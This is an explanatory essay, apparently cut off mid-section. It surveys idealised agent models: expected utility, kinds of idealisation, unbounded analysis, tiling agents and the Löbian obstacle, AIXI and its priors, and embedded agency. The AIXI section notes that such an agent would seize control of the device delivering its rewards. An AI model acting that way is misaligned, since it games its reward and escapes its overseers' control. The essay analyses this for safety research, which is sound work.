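# Idealised models of agency and what they say about real agents

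## What an idealised agent model is and what it assumes

An agent model formally describes a system as having beliefs and goals and choosing its actions accordingly. Economists model consumers and firms this way, philosophers model rational people, and computer scientists model robots and other AI systems. Nearly all of these models are idealised, meaning that their builders make assumptions they know to be false, such as that the agent never contradicts itself or can calculate anything instantly, because the simpler agent is easier to reason about. Researchers have proved a good deal about idealised agents, but they disagree about how much of it holds for people, animals and AI systems. Most of that disagreement concerns the false assumptions.

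### A robot chooses a route

David Poole and Alan Mackworth introduce the standard calculation with a delivery robot in *12.2 One-Off Decisions*, a section of their artificial intelligence textbook. The robot has to get to the mail room. It has a 20% chance of slipping off course and falling down the stairs if it takes the short route, and a 1% chance if it takes the long route, which is much slower. It can also wear pads, which soften a fall but add weight. Each possible outcome has a utility, a number from 0 to 100 for how good it is.

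| Choice | Chance of a fall | Utility if it falls | Utility if it does not | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short way, pads | 0.2 | 35 | 95 | 83 |
| Short way, no pads | 0.2 | 3 | 100 | 80.6 |
| Long way, no pads | 0.01 | 0 | 80 | 79.2 |
| Long way, pads | 0.01 | 30 | 75 | 74.55 |

The last column is the average of the two utilities, weighted by their probabilities. For the short way without pads, this is 0.2 × 3 + 0.8 × 100 = 80.6. In general, the expected utility of an action *a* is the sum, over every outcome *o*, of P(*o* given *a*) × u(*o*). The robot should put on its pads and take the short way.

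An expected utility maximiser is an agent that always picks the action with the highest expected utility. The term describes the agent's choices, however it arrives at them. A robot with "pads on, short way" wired in by its builder would make the same choice here without calculating any expected utilities. Thoma, in *Decision Theory*, accordingly states the requirement as maximising expected utility or acting as if one did.

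Most agents act more than once and learn things in between, so theorists usually study policies, which are rules that give the agent's action in every situation it might meet. *9.3 Sequential Decisions*, from an earlier edition of the same textbook, gives the examples "always bring the umbrella" and "bring the umbrella only if the forecast is rainy". An optimal policy scores as high as any policy can. For agents that can see which state the world is in, *9.5 Decision Processes* has a stricter definition, under which a policy is optimal if no other policy has a higher expected value from any state.

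### What the calculation takes for granted

The arithmetic is trivial. The work went into the table, and whoever filled it in made at least five large assumptions.

One assumption is that the list of outcomes is complete. The robot's table has eight entries, and none of them is "knocks over a visitor". Leonard Savage, whose 1954 theory set the pattern for the field, wanted outcomes to include everything that might happen to the person. He called a problem specified that fully a "grand world" problem, and nobody can write one down. Thoma reports the philosopher James Joyce's view that to use a coarser, "small world" table, the agent must have good reason to believe that the full table would give the same answer. An agent that has never seen the full table may struggle to find such a reason.

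The model also assumes exact probabilities, and how much harm this false precision does depends on the problem. Suppose the robot owns no pads. The short way is then better, by 80.6 to 79.2, but only while the chance of a fall is below 20.8/97, or about 0.214. An engineer who had watched fifty trips and ten falls would estimate the chance at 0.2 with a standard error of nearly 0.06, about four times the distance between the estimate and that threshold. If the robot has its pads, the problem mostly goes away, because the short way with pads is best for any chance of a fall between about 0.135 and 0.263.

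Poole and Mackworth set the utilities by comparing gambles. The utility of 35 for a padded fall on the short way means that the agent is indifferent between that outcome and a lottery with a 35% chance of the best outcome (a quick trip, no pads, no fall) and a 65% chance of the worst (an unpadded fall on the long way). The agent must therefore have a definite answer to every such comparison, and its answers must be consistent with each other. They must also stay the same over time, since a robot that cared about speed in the morning and safety in the afternoon would need a separate utility table for each.

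Computation is free. With four options this hardly matters, but every further yes-or-no choice doubles the number of combinations, and thirty such choices make more than a billion. Nothing in the table lowers the value of arriving quickly while the robot sits in the corridor working through them. (Research on bounded rationality, which judges decisions relative to limited time, information and computing power, starts from that cost.)

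Last, the model assumes a clean boundary between the agent and the world. The robot makes its two choices, and chance determines the rest. A fall has a utility, 3 or 35, but in the model it cannot damage the processor that will make the next decision or change the robot's goals. An embedded agent has no such guarantee, because it is part of the world it reasons about, and that world can change or destroy it.

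### Leaving things out and getting them wrong on purpose

Leaving the robot's colour out of the table is an abstraction, because it omits a fact without stating anything false. The fixed 20% chance of a fall is an idealisation, because the true chance surely varies with the load and the state of the floor, and the modeller used a single number anyway. Weisberg (2007), in *Three Kinds of Idealization*, defines idealisation as the intentional introduction of distortion into scientific theories. Not all philosophers use the terms this way. Roussos (2021), in *Normative Formal Epistemology as Modelling*, counts omissions as a kind of idealisation ("Aristotelian", against "Galilean" for distortions), while noting that some authors call them abstractions.

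An omission can also become a false assumption when someone uses the model for a new purpose. Using a table with no column for thinking time only to find the best route assumes nothing about how long thinking takes. If an engineer then has the robot run the whole calculation before every trip, believing that good decisions are made this way, the engineer is treating thinking time as zero.

Weisberg sorts idealisations by the reasons that scientists have for them. In Galilean idealisation the reason is tractability. A physicist treats a pendulum as swinging without air resistance because the equations are then easy to solve, and expects to put the air back later. Ernan McMullin, who gave the practice its name in 1985, thought such distortions legitimate as long as science could in principle replace them, as *Idealized Models, Holistic Distortions, and Universality* recounts. (Replacing a false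 assumption with a more realistic one is de-idealisation; Luo and Chua (2026), in *De-Idealizing De-Idealization*, argue that philosophers have held it to too strict a standard.)

In minimalist idealisation, the modeller keeps only the factors that make a difference to what is being explained, with no commitment to adding the others later. To explain why halving the volume of a thin gas doubles its pressure, for example, a physicist can assume that the molecules never collide. Real molecules collide constantly, but the collisions don't affect this result, and including them in the model would not explain it any better.

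In multiple-models idealisation, scientists keep several incompatible models of one thing and choose among them by purpose. Roussos borrows an example from the philosopher Paul Teller, that scientists model water as a continuous, incompressible medium to study waves and as separate, jostling particles to study how a drop of ink spreads. Walmsley objects, in *Everything Wrong with Multi-Model Idealization*, that the minimalist kind of idealisation is too minimal and that the multiple-models kind misdescribes ensemble modelling, an important way scientists now use many models together.

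The classification is still useful for agent models because, as Elliott-Graves and Weisberg (2014) stress in *Idealization*, each kind of idealisation has its own justification. A Galilean defence of assuming unlimited computing power must explain what happens when the limits are restored. A minimalist defence assumes that the limits make no difference to the behaviour under study, so it fails if they do. The multiple-models defence is the least demanding, but it covers only the questions for which the model was chosen, and a theorist who applies the result to another question can no longer rely on it. Writers on agency rarely say which defence they have in mind, and readers often have to infer it from what the writers would accept as a refutation.

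### Two senses of "unbounded"

Theorists call many of these agents "unbounded". In the strict sense, this means that an agent has more computing power than any physical machine could have. The word is also used loosely to cover other simplifying assumptions: the agent knows its environment perfectly or can simulate all of it, the two take turns so that nothing changes while the agent thinks, and only observations and actions pass between them. Unbounded analysis, the study of how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power before working out how to solve it on real machines, requires only the assumption about computing power.

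A model can require infeasible computation without misrepresenting the agent's world, and vice versa. A program that plays perfect chess by searching every possible continuation has a finite search, given the rule that ends a game in a draw after fifty moves without a capture or a pawn move, but no computer could finish it. Yet the program's picture of chess is accurate, because chess does proceed in turns, under known rules, and nothing that happens on the board can alter how a player works. The delivery robot needs only arithmetic that a child could do, but its picture of the corridor is false in almost every respect.

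More computing power would bring a real system closer to the chess program. By itself, it would not complete the robot's list of outcomes or protect its processor from a fall down the stairs.

### Describing, evaluating, designing

People use the same formula for different purposes. An economist may use expected utility to predict or explain what people do, a philosopher to evaluate whether a choice was rational, and an engineer to design a machine that chooses well. *Decision Theory and Rationality*, a book by José Luis Bermúdez that Buchak (2009) reviewed, is about whether a single theory can guide decision makers, assess them, and also predict and explain what they do.

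One medical experiment used separate agent models to describe people's choices and to judge them. *Normative Models and Their Success* (Beck and Jahn 2021) describes this 2001 experiment, in which Han Bleichrodt and colleagues asked participants to rank treatments. Some treatments guaranteed a certain number of extra years of life, while others offered a chance of more years but carried a risk of immediate death. The experimenters fitted a model to each participant's answers using cumulative prospect theory, which is designed to capture how people actually respond to risk. From that model they derived an expected utility model of the same person, which they took to show how the person *should* have ranked the treatments. If a participant's actual ranking differed from this second model, they counted the difference as a fault in the ranking.

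A model that is false of everyone can still reasonably serve as a benchmark. *Separating the whack from the chaff in critiques of decision theory* (2025), a post on a Columbia University statistics blog, defends decision theory in this way, as a logic of consistent choice against which human habits of judgement can be compared. On that reading, evidence that people violate the theory is no objection to it. Weatherson, in *The End of Decision Theory*, comes close to the opposite view. He thinks that the theory describes how an idealised agent decides, and that this helps to explain real behaviour where the differences between that agent and us are small. He also thinks that we should not try to be more like the agent, since much of what it does makes sense only because of those differences. For example, an agent with a perfect memory has no reason to write a shopping list, but a forgetful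 person who copied it would forget things they needed.

Thoma allows for a milder version of the same worry. Expected utility theory could be right about which actions are rational and still be a bad guide if most people calculate expected utilities badly and do better with simple rules of thumb.

In AI safety the sharpest contrast is between designing agents and describing them. John Wentworth, who works on theories of agency, argues in *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* that the two require different proofs. A designer wants an existence result, which shows that at least one design has certain desirable properties, even if countless other agents lack them. Someone who wants to understand bacteria, markets or people needs to show that every system with certain properties must also have a certain structure. Wentworth's example is logical induction, a method for assigning probabilities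 to mathematical statements that eventually arrives at sensible ones despite finite resources. He counts it as a major step for design, but it is of little use for describing existing agents, because bacteria and cats, and probably humans, have no logical inductor inside them.

Strong assumptions therefore affect designers and describers differently. Each one shrinks the class of agents that a theorem covers. This is acceptable to a designer as long as somebody could build at least one agent in the class, but an assumption such as unlimited computing power leaves none. For a describer, every agent excluded is a real creature that the theorem no longer covers. A proof about all agents with complete preferences, for example, gives no information about a cat without them. Abram Demski, another researcher in the area, adds in *coherent care* that the purpose of a model also changes what counts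 as a decision problem. An adviser looks at one moment, with the agent's beliefs and available actions held fixed, whereas a designer has to ask how a whole decision procedure performs across the situations it could be put in.

Whether an idealisation is large or small depends on what the model is for. *Idealisations in Economics*, a post on the blog Crooked Timber, borrows an illustration from Milton Friedman: air makes very little difference to how fast a baseball falls from a low height, but a big difference to a feather. Similarly, assuming that the robot computes instantly is harmless when someone is judging afterwards whether the short way was the better choice, but it ruins the design if the robot needs an hour to find that out.

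Evaluation has a trap of its own, which is to mistake a convenience for a standard. Colyvan (2013), in *Idealisations in normative models*, argues that very often the so-called norms of rationality are "mere idealisations invoked to make life easier", much like the assumption in fluid mechanics that fluids are incompressible. Beck and Jahn apply the idea to the four conditions behind expected utility:

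- Completeness: the agent can rank any two options, or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: an agent that prefers A to B and B to C also prefers A to C.
- Independence: mixing two options with the same chance of some third option does not change which of the two the agent prefers.
- Continuity: for any middling option there is some gamble between a better and a worse one that the agent finds exactly as good.

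People violate all four axioms. Beck and Jahn judge that only transitivity can confidently be called something people *ought* to satisfy. Philosophers have argued about independence since the 1940s. Continuity is assumed mainly for mathematical convenience, and completeness usually misrepresents agents who find two goods impossible to compare.

Roussos gives a similar diagnosis of logical omniscience, which is certainty about every truth of logic. Standard Bayesian agents, which hold their beliefs as probabilities, have this property, and some philosophers regard it as an ideal. Roussos suggests that it can be an artefact of combining a plausible norm with a convenient but false assumption. The norm is that an agent should be at least as confident in anything it knows to follow from a claim as it is in the claim itself, and the assumption is that the agent knows everything that follows.

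If Colyvan is right, an agent's distance from the model is a poor measure of its irrationality. Someone who cannot rank a life in music against a life in medicine violates completeness, but on Beck and Jahn's view has usually made no mistake. Someone who prefers music to medicine, medicine to law and law to music violates transitivity, and probably has made a mistake. The mathematics of expected utility excludes both people equally, so the reason for treating them differently has to come from outside the mathematics.

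## The case for solving the problem without practical limits first

Some AI safety researchers begin with an agent that has unlimited computing power, one of the least realistic agents they could choose. They expect to put the limits back later, so their defence is Galilean in Weisberg's sense. Eliezer Yudkowsky, co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), has set out the argument in detail, using chess as his main example.

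### Poe, Shannon and Deep Blue

In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe wrote an essay on the Mechanical Turk, a cabinet that appeared to play chess by clockwork. He correctly argued that a person was hidden inside, but he also argued that no machine could ever play chess. He thought Charles Babbage's calculating machine was possible because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, and gears can reproduce that. In chess, he thought, no particular move follows necessarily from a position, and the opponent can upset any plan. Poe concluded that a mind must be choosing the moves, and he believed that one could prove this mathematically.

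Claude Shannon's 1950 paper, the first on computer chess, describes exhaustive search, the method Poe had missed. The program follows every move and every reply to the end of the game, then works backwards. A position is won if the player to move can reach a position that is lost for the opponent, and lost if every move leads to a position that is won for the opponent. The remaining positions are draws. The opponent's freedom to choose moves, which Poe thought ruled out a chess-playing machine, only adds branches to the tree. No computer could finish this search, so Shannon also described a practical substitute that searches a smaller tree and scores the positions where it stops by rules such as counting the pieces.

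Another 47 years passed before IBM's Deep Blue beat the world champion, Garry Kasparov, in 1997. Besides faster hardware, programmers needed new ideas such as alpha-beta pruning, which drops a move as soon as one reply shows it to be worse than an alternative already found. Yudkowsky therefore admits that a solution in principle can be half a century away from a solution in practice. But he thinks Poe's problem was different, because Poe could not have described a chess program for a machine of any size. On Yudkowsky's account, Poe lacked the theory of computation that Shannon had, which Alan Turing, Alonzo Church and others had worked out on paper.

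He concludes that anyone who cannot say how to solve a problem with unlimited computing power cannot solve it with less. Nobody can write a program that would be a safe and benevolent AI even on a computer larger than the universe, so a shortage of computing power cannot be the only obstacle. Hutter (2003) similarly observes in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* that unlimited computing makes perfect chess trivial, but not driving a car or surviving in nature, because those problems are already hard to define well enough to give to a computer.

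A program that solves a problem on a laptop also solves it on a bigger machine, so a problem that no program can solve with unlimited computing power can't be solved with limited power either. This doesn't mean anyone has to find the unlimited solution *first*. Driverless taxis now carry passengers on public roads, and their engineers did not wait for a mathematical definition of driving. Yudkowsky accepts this case, and says a paper on steering an ideal robotic car with infinite computing power would be pointless, because working code exists and nobody is confused about how to write it. The method is meant for problems where people don't yet understand what the work consists of, and much of the disagreement over it concerns whether AI safety is still such a problem.

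### When more computation makes things worse

The principle can also wrongly suggest that a limited agent is just a cut-down version of an unlimited one. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes an agent that does worse when it has more time to think.

The agent can take a five-dollar bill or a ten-dollar bill, and it cares only about money. It has its own source code and that of its world. It spends a fixed time searching for proofs of sentences of the form "if the agent takes the five it gets *x*, and if it takes the ten it gets *y*". If it finds a proof in which *x* is greater than *y*, it takes the five, and otherwise it takes the ten.

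Such a proof would be surprising. Let P be the sentence "if the agent takes the five, it gets 5, and if it takes the ten, it gets 0".

1. Suppose that P has a proof and the agent finds it. Then the agent takes the five.
2. In that case P is true. Its first half is obviously right. Its second half is true as well, because logic counts an "if" sentence as true whenever the "if" part is false, and the agent does not take the ten.
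3. The agent's proof system can follow this reasoning, so it can prove that if P is provable, P is true.
4. Löb's theorem, a result in logic from 1955, says that a system that can prove this can also prove P itself.

P therefore has a proof. An agent that searches long enough finds it and takes the five, while one that gives up sooner takes the ten. Demski and Garrabrant admit they "slightly cheated" by making the ten the default, but they treat the example as one case of a wider problem, in which an agent wrongly believes an option is bad, so it never tries the option and never discovers the mistake.

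This shows that a practical limit can remove a difficulty, but it doesn't refute the literal principle, because an unlimited computer can run the short search too. A critic could say that the theorist created the paradox by going to infinity, and the physicist E. T. Jaynes warned that paradoxes often come from taking a mathematical limit too early. For this reason, some defenders accept only unbounded algorithms that bounded ones approach as they get more computing power. But the five-and-ten agent meets that condition, because its error begins at some finite amount of search and remains as the search grows. Engineers who had tested only the version with the short search would have thought the design sound.

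Limits can also change what the problem is. Deciding what to think about may be most of the work for a limited agent, but an agent with unlimited time never has to do it.

### Yudkowsky's reasons

Yudkowsky gives four reasons for working with such unrealistic agents. One is that the confusing part of a problem is easiest to see by itself. Deep Blue's code was far more complicated than Shannon's outline and would have been a worse way to explain to Poe how a machine could play chess.

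A complete specification also settles arguments about what a proposal implies. When a critic finds a flaw in a vague design, its author can reply that they meant something else. Yudkowsky regards AIXI, an agent that Marcus Hutter defined in 2000, as a turning point for this reason. When people pointed out that AIXI would try to seize control of the channel that delivers its rewards, nobody could answer that they had misunderstood the design.

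He also suggests that more capable agents may be less idiosyncratic. Early chess programs made strange moves because of quirks in their algorithms, whereas modern ones, to a human observer, simply make good moves. This seems to me the weakest of the four arguments if it is meant to cover AI in general, because chess has correct answers that good programs can converge on.

The remaining reason is that experiments on existing systems are often poorly suited to the question. Yudkowsky's example is an AI that reasons freely about changing its own code and has justified beliefs about how the altered versions would behave. He thought the algorithms of the time could not represent this naturally, so a working demonstration would have had to be heavily contrived. Researchers still disagree about how much experiments can settle.

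A drawback of this method is that nobody can run the program, so some mistakes that running it would expose at once can go unnoticed. Yudkowsky imagines a philosopher of chess who builds a theory on the "ideal goodness" of each move, gives it a Greek letter, and never says how to calculate it. Trying to write the program would expose the gap, as would trying to outline it on a whiteboard, which is quicker. Yudkowsky asks theorists to do at least the outline.

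### Approving a successor

Yudkowsky warns of two ways an unbounded analysis can falsely appear to solve a problem. Both can happen in the tiling-agents problem, in which an agent can rewrite itself or build a successor. If the successor resembles its maker and can build another like itself, the agents repeat like tiles on a floor. LessWrong's *Tiling Agents* states the question as how the original agent can trust that later ones will keep goals similar to its own.

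With unlimited computing power, an agent could simulate its successor exactly, work out everything it would do, and approve it if the results were good. But an agent can only simulate another one exactly if it is the larger of the two, so it could only approve successors smaller than itself, never an improved version. This solution simplifies away the confusing part of the problem. Yudkowsky says that a typical warning sign of this is a paper that was too easy to write, and his remedy is to turn whatever is missing into a new requirement. Here, the agent must approve its successor on general grounds, without knowing each thing it will do. He calls this Vingean reflection, after the novelist Vernor Vinge.

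The other failure is to keep the confusing part but hide it in a term that nobody can calculate. For tiling agents, a theorist might define the value of a successor as the expected value of its actions if it reasons correctly, plus a correction, which no programmer could write, for the chance that it does not. Yudkowsky's own example is an agent that calculates how its movements will affect the world and adds a residual term for any effects on its own hardware or thinking, such as those of dropping an anvil on its head.

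A more serious attempt uses logic. The agent lives in a world with known rules and acts only when it can prove that the action is good. It wants to build a successor that also acts only on such proofs, using the same proof system. To approve the successor, the agent must infer "this action is good" from "the successor will have proved that this action is good", for actions it has not yet considered. This requires the agent to trust its own proof system in general, which Löb's theorem rules out. A system that could prove "if this is provable, it is true" for every sentence could prove every sentence, including the false ones. Researchers call this the Löbian obstacle.

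Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff published partial solutions in 2013. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013) describes two of their constructions, each an infinite sequence of agents in which every agent can justify activating the next and none falls below a set level of deductive power. The underlying difficulty remains, because an agent cannot affirm that even its present reasoning is sound. The paper suggests letting the second agent think but not act, which for a self-modifying machine could mean restricting which parts of its own code it may rewrite.

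Yudkowsky concedes that the obstacle might be a product of the logical setting, and that agents who reason with probabilities might escape it. He treats showing how they could as a challenge, and Abram Demski is still working on a version of it. MATS's *Abram Demski* outlines his project for applicants to a research training programme. The project is about when one logical inductor should trust another, with one representing human intellectual progress and the other AI progress. The obstacle also affects fields outside AI. According to *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024), several standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent once agents can reason about themselves, and most models of agency in game theory, computer science and philosophy rely on these logics. The paper proposes two replacements. *The Self-Improvement Problem* (2026) places its results alongside this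 work and Jürgen Schmidhuber's Gödel machine of 2003, a design for a program that rewrites its own code only after proving that the change is worthwhile.

A sharply stated problem is useful, but Shannon had more than that in 1950, because he could describe a program that plays chess perfectly. For tiling agents, theorists have partial constructions but no generally accepted solution, even on an infinite computer.

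### AIXI, term by term

AIXI comes closer to what Shannon had. Hutter begins with an agent that knows exactly how its environment works. Such an agent could find the best policy by checking every possible course of behaviour over its lifetime, and Hutter remarks that this unrealistic assumption "has trivialized everything". The hard part is acting well in an unknown world. To solve this, Hutter has the agent consider every computable world at once and give more weight to the simpler ones.

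In each cycle the agent acts, then receives an observation and a reward. It chooses its action in cycle *k* by this formula:

```
a_k := argmax   Σ    ...  max   Σ    [r_k + ... + r_m]   Σ   2^(-ℓ(q))
         a_k  o_k r_k     a_m  o_m r_m                   q

where the last sum covers every program q such that
U(q, a_1 ... a_m) = o_1 r_1 ... o_m r_m
```

| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| *k*, *m* | The current cycle and the last cycle of the agent's life |
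| *a*, *o*, *r* | An action, an observation and a reward |
| *q* | A program that might be the environment: it takes in actions and puts out observations and rewards |
| *U* | A universal Turing machine, an idealised computer that can run any program |
| *U*(*q*, …) = … | The condition that *q*, given these actions, produces exactly these observations and rewards |
| ℓ(*q*) | The length of *q* in bits |
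| 2^(−ℓ(*q*)) | The weight of *q*, which halves with every extra bit |
| Σ over *o* and *r* | A weighted sum over everything the agent might observe and receive |
| max, argmax | The value of the best action, and the action that achieves it |

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. AIXI takes all the programs that are consistent with its history, gives shorter ones more weight, uses them to predict the rewards of every possible future, and picks the action that starts the best plan.

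Suppose one cycle is left and only two programs fit the history. One is 10 bits long and gives a reward of 1 for pressing left and 0 for pressing right. The other is 12 bits long and gives 0 for left and 3 for right. The shorter program has four times the weight, so AIXI treats it as 80% likely. The expected reward is 0.8 for pressing left and 0.6 for pressing right, so AIXI presses left. If it receives nothing, the shorter program no longer fits the history and drops out of the sum. If more cycles remained, the formula would also count the value of this information.

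AIXI let researchers discuss general intelligence without first agreeing on which algorithms produce it. *Open Problems in Universal Induction & Intelligence* (2009) calls it a "gold standard" for practical programs to aim at, much as chess programs approximate a full search. Shane Legg and Hutter defined a numerical measure of intelligence as the average reward an agent earns across all computable environments, with more weight on simple ones, and AIXI gets the highest possible score. *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Hutter, 2012) reports that a practical approximation of AIXI had learned noughts and crosses, Pacman and a simple form of poker by trial and error, without being given the rules.

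The safety argument about the reward channel is easy to check against the formula. AIXI maximises only the sum of the *r* terms, and the formula does not distinguish a reward for doing the task from a reward obtained by taking over the device that delivers rewards. If the programs that fit the history predict more reward from taking over the device, AIXI will do so.

No computer can run AIXI. The sum covers infinitely many programs, and no algorithm can determine in general which of them will ever produce an output. Hutter therefore defined a limited version, AIXItl, and showed that it is, in a formal sense, at least as intelligent as any agent with program length *l* and computing time *t* per cycle. Its own computing time is of the order of *t* × 2^*l*. For programs of 100 bits, about thirteen characters of text, 2^*l* is already above 10^30. AIXItl is computable, but it is hardly more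 practical than searching the whole tree of chess.

### What a bad prior does to AIXI

Hutter argued in 2003 that AIXI was the most intelligent "unbiased" agent possible. However, the formula leaves open the choice of universal machine, *U*. A program that is short on one machine may be long on another, so this choice determines which worlds count as simple. It also sets the agent's prior, the weights it gives to possible worlds before it has seen anything.

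The choice of universal Turing machine hardly matters for pure prediction, because changing it changes the number of errors a Solomonoff predictor makes on a computable sequence by at most a constant. Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, proved that AIXI has no such guarantee. The difference arises because a predictor sees the right answer whatever it guessed, whereas an agent sees only the results of the actions it takes.

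Leike and Hutter's clearest example is the "dogmatic prior". It is built around a computable policy, such as always doing nothing, and a world that behaves normally while the agent follows that policy. After the first departure, this world gives zero reward forever, an outcome they call hell. The prior puts most of its weight on this world and a small share, ε, on an ordinary mixture of worlds. While the agent obeys, both parts of the prior make the same predictions, so no observation can shift the weights. If ε is 0.01 and rewards run from 0 to 1, the agent remains about 99% sure that disobedience leads to hell. The expected value of disobeying is therefore less than 0.01, even if it would bring the maximum reward in every other world. The agent obeys as long as it expects more than 0.01 from doing so, and never finds out that hell does not exist.

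This prior can make AIXI worse than chance. If the dogmatic policy predicts only every third bit of a sequence correctly, AIXI with this prior will also get a third of the bits right, whereas random guessing would get half. The bad machine can still resemble a good one in some respects. For ε of 0.01, it can simulate the good machine using only 7 extra bits.

Another construction, the "indifference prior", applies to an agent with a fixed lifetime. The machine scrambles the agent's actions with a string of bits before passing them to the environment, and the prior gives every string equal weight. On average, no action then makes any difference, so every policy is optimal. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) adds a "Gödel prior" that prevents AIXItl from taking any action.

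These results damage the claims that AIXI is optimal. On the Legg–Hutter measure, AIXI with a dogmatic prior can score arbitrarily close to the minimum, and for a suitable choice of machine, doing nothing scores close to the maximum. Hutter had also proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter show that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments, because for any policy and any rival, there is an environment that gives endless reward to the first and none to the second from the moment they act differently. They conclude that all remaining optimality results for AIXI are either trivial or subjective.

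Some useful results still hold. AIXI learns to predict the value of the actions it takes, though not of those it avoids. Extra exploration can also overcome a bad prior. An agent called BayesExp explores enough to approach the best achievable value on average over time, whichever machine its prior is based on, but it has to try things that it believes are very likely to be extremely harmful or dangerous. Since this standard only requires an agent to do as well as possible from its current situation, an agent can also meet it by entering a trap where its actions make little difference.

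Any universal machine gives a complete program, so the choice of *U* is not quite the undefined residual term that Yudkowsky warned about. But the word "unbiased" does require a natural machine, and nobody has found one. In 2010 Markus Müller tried to rank machines by how easily they simulate each other, and found that no stable ranking of the required kind exists. More computing power would not help, since AIXI already has an unlimited amount. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report that Hutter co-wrote, still describes universal AI as the theoretically well understood endpoint of machine intelligence. That description is fair if it means that researchers know exactly what the agent is and can prove things about it, including its faults, but more doubtful if it means that they know it is the best possible agent.

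### An agent outside its world

AIXI also stands outside the world it acts on. Demski and Garrabrant illustrate this by contrasting Alexei, who plays a video game, with Emmy, an embedded agent. Alexei sees the game only through a screen, affects it only through a controller, and can hold all of it in his head. Emmy is smaller than the world she is trying to change, so she cannot store a complete model of it. She is also made of the same material as everything else in it, so she can alter herself.

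AIXI is a good theory of Alexei. For Emmy, Demski and Garrabrant divide the work into four connected problems:

- Decision theory: what it means to compare actions when the agent's choice is itself a fact about the world, as in the five-and-ten case.
- Embedded world-models: how to reason when the true world is too big to be among the agent's hypotheses.
- Robust delegation: how to build a more intelligent successor that keeps the original goals, which includes the tiling problem.
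- Subsystem alignment: how to keep the agent's own parts from working against it.

Part of AIXI's trouble here comes from the idealisation itself. AIXI considers only worlds that a program can compute or approximate from below, and no program can compute or approximate AIXI in this way. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) points out that AIXI's hypotheses therefore exclude any world that contains a second AIXI. Two ordinary programs would not face this problem, because each is computable, but they would have Emmy's problem that neither can hold a full model of a world that includes the other.

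The obvious fix is to let the agent treat its own actions as part of what it has to predict. Many researchers assumed this would fail, but nobody seems to have analysed it in detail until Wyeth and Hutter (2025) did in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. Their "joint AIXI" applies the same universal prior to the whole sequence of actions, observations and rewards. They tested it mathematically in what may be the simplest possible environment, where the agent outputs 0 or 1 and receives that number as its reward. For some sequences of actions, joint AIXI never reliably learns to predict that the reward will equal the action.

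A technical change repairs much of this. The universal prior assigns some probability to the sequence stopping. Rescaling the prior so that the probabilities of the next symbol always add up to one lets the agent learn to predict any deterministic computable environment, whatever actions it takes. Wyeth and Hutter doubt that this extends to environments that involve chance, but they leave the question open. They also don't know whether the original failure would occur in practice, because their proof uses actions chosen by an adversary, and joint AIXI might never choose such a sequence itself.

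They are more hopeful about reflective AIXI, which MIRI researchers developed in 2015. It uses a "reflective oracle", a hypothetical device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the device itself. Where a definite answer would contradict itself, the oracle answers at random. With this oracle, the agent and the worlds it considers are equally hard to compute, so one of those worlds can contain the agent. Some reflective oracles are computable in the limit, meaning a program can approximate them with guesses that eventually settle. Reflective AIXI therefore has a randomised algorithm that one could stop at any time for its current best answer. No one has shown that AIXI itself has such an algorithm.

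Laurent Orseau and Mark Ring went further in 2012, proposing to treat the agent as just a group of bits in the computer that runs the world. Wyeth and Hutter think this seems to capture every problem of embeddedness, but they doubt it is a useful theory of intelligence because it assumes so little. Reflective AIXI assumes more and yields more theorems, but it still has unlimited computing power. Wyeth and Hutter call this its main and serious limitation, because it leaves unclear how such an agent would treat the chance to improve itself.

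## The case that real agents are not approximations of the ideal

Theorists who start with an unlimited agent and plan to add limits later assume that a real agent is roughly the ideal one with less computing power. Some researchers think this assumption is probably wrong. Everyone accepts that nobody can build an ideal agent, but these sceptics also doubt that minds have an ideal form to fall short of, and some doubt that "agent" is the best description of the AI systems people worry about.

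### Momentum and fitness

The best-known version of this doubt comes from the AI researcher Richard Ngo, who argued in 2018 that intelligence is more like evolutionary fitness than momentum. Momentum has a precise equation, and physicists can prove things about it. Fitness is just as central to biology, but no biologist can write down a simple equation for an organism's fitness in terms of more basic traits. Ngo thinks no such equation exists. An animal's fitness depends on its whole body, its genes and its surroundings (thick fur helps in the Arctic but is dangerous in a desert), so an exact formula would have to describe all of them.

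Ngo called the mindset in which intelligence is more like momentum "realism about rationality". People with this mindset find it natural to think that a simple and powerful theory of intelligence exists, and that there is an ideal decision theory. They also tend to think that contradictory preferences are really bad, even when they never harm the person who has them. Ngo did not claim that all of this was false. But he did not count AIXI as the simple theory, for the same reason that he would not call physics a simple and powerful description of biology.

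Ngo's main evidence was that intelligence is messy in people, in animals and in neural networks. A realist can answer that human minds cope with many problems evolution never prepared them for, which suggests that something general underlies the mess. Ngo anticipated this reply and pointed out that an animal can also thrive in a place its ancestors never saw, yet nobody concludes from this that fitness has a simple formula. His comparison blocks the realist's inference but doesn't show that realism is false, and Ngo said he was mainly explaining his position, not justifying it.

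The essay grew out of a conversation about morality. Ngo had said that evolution gave people a jumble of moral intuitions, and that it was fine if some of them contradicted each other. His friend thought this was like having an intuition that 51 is prime and adopting it as an axiom. The friend added that such a contradiction would break Ngo's thinking if someone scaled him up to a vastly larger brain. Ngo replied that a much smarter agent might still be a patchwork of modules, and that there might be no single correct way to scale him up.

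Only the last reply threatens idealised models. If Ngo could be scaled up in several ways, and the resulting agents would want different things, then there is no single answer to what he would want if he were perfectly rational, and nobody can say how far the real Ngo is from the ideal.

### Perfect fitness

By 2020 Ngo thought he had put the point badly. He now said the core disagreement was over how much we can learn from the limiting case of arbitrarily high intelligence about the AI systems whose behaviour worries us. He separated this from the question of how lawlike intelligence is in the forms we can study. Someone could expect to find good general laws of intelligence and still doubt that "perfect rationality" means anything.

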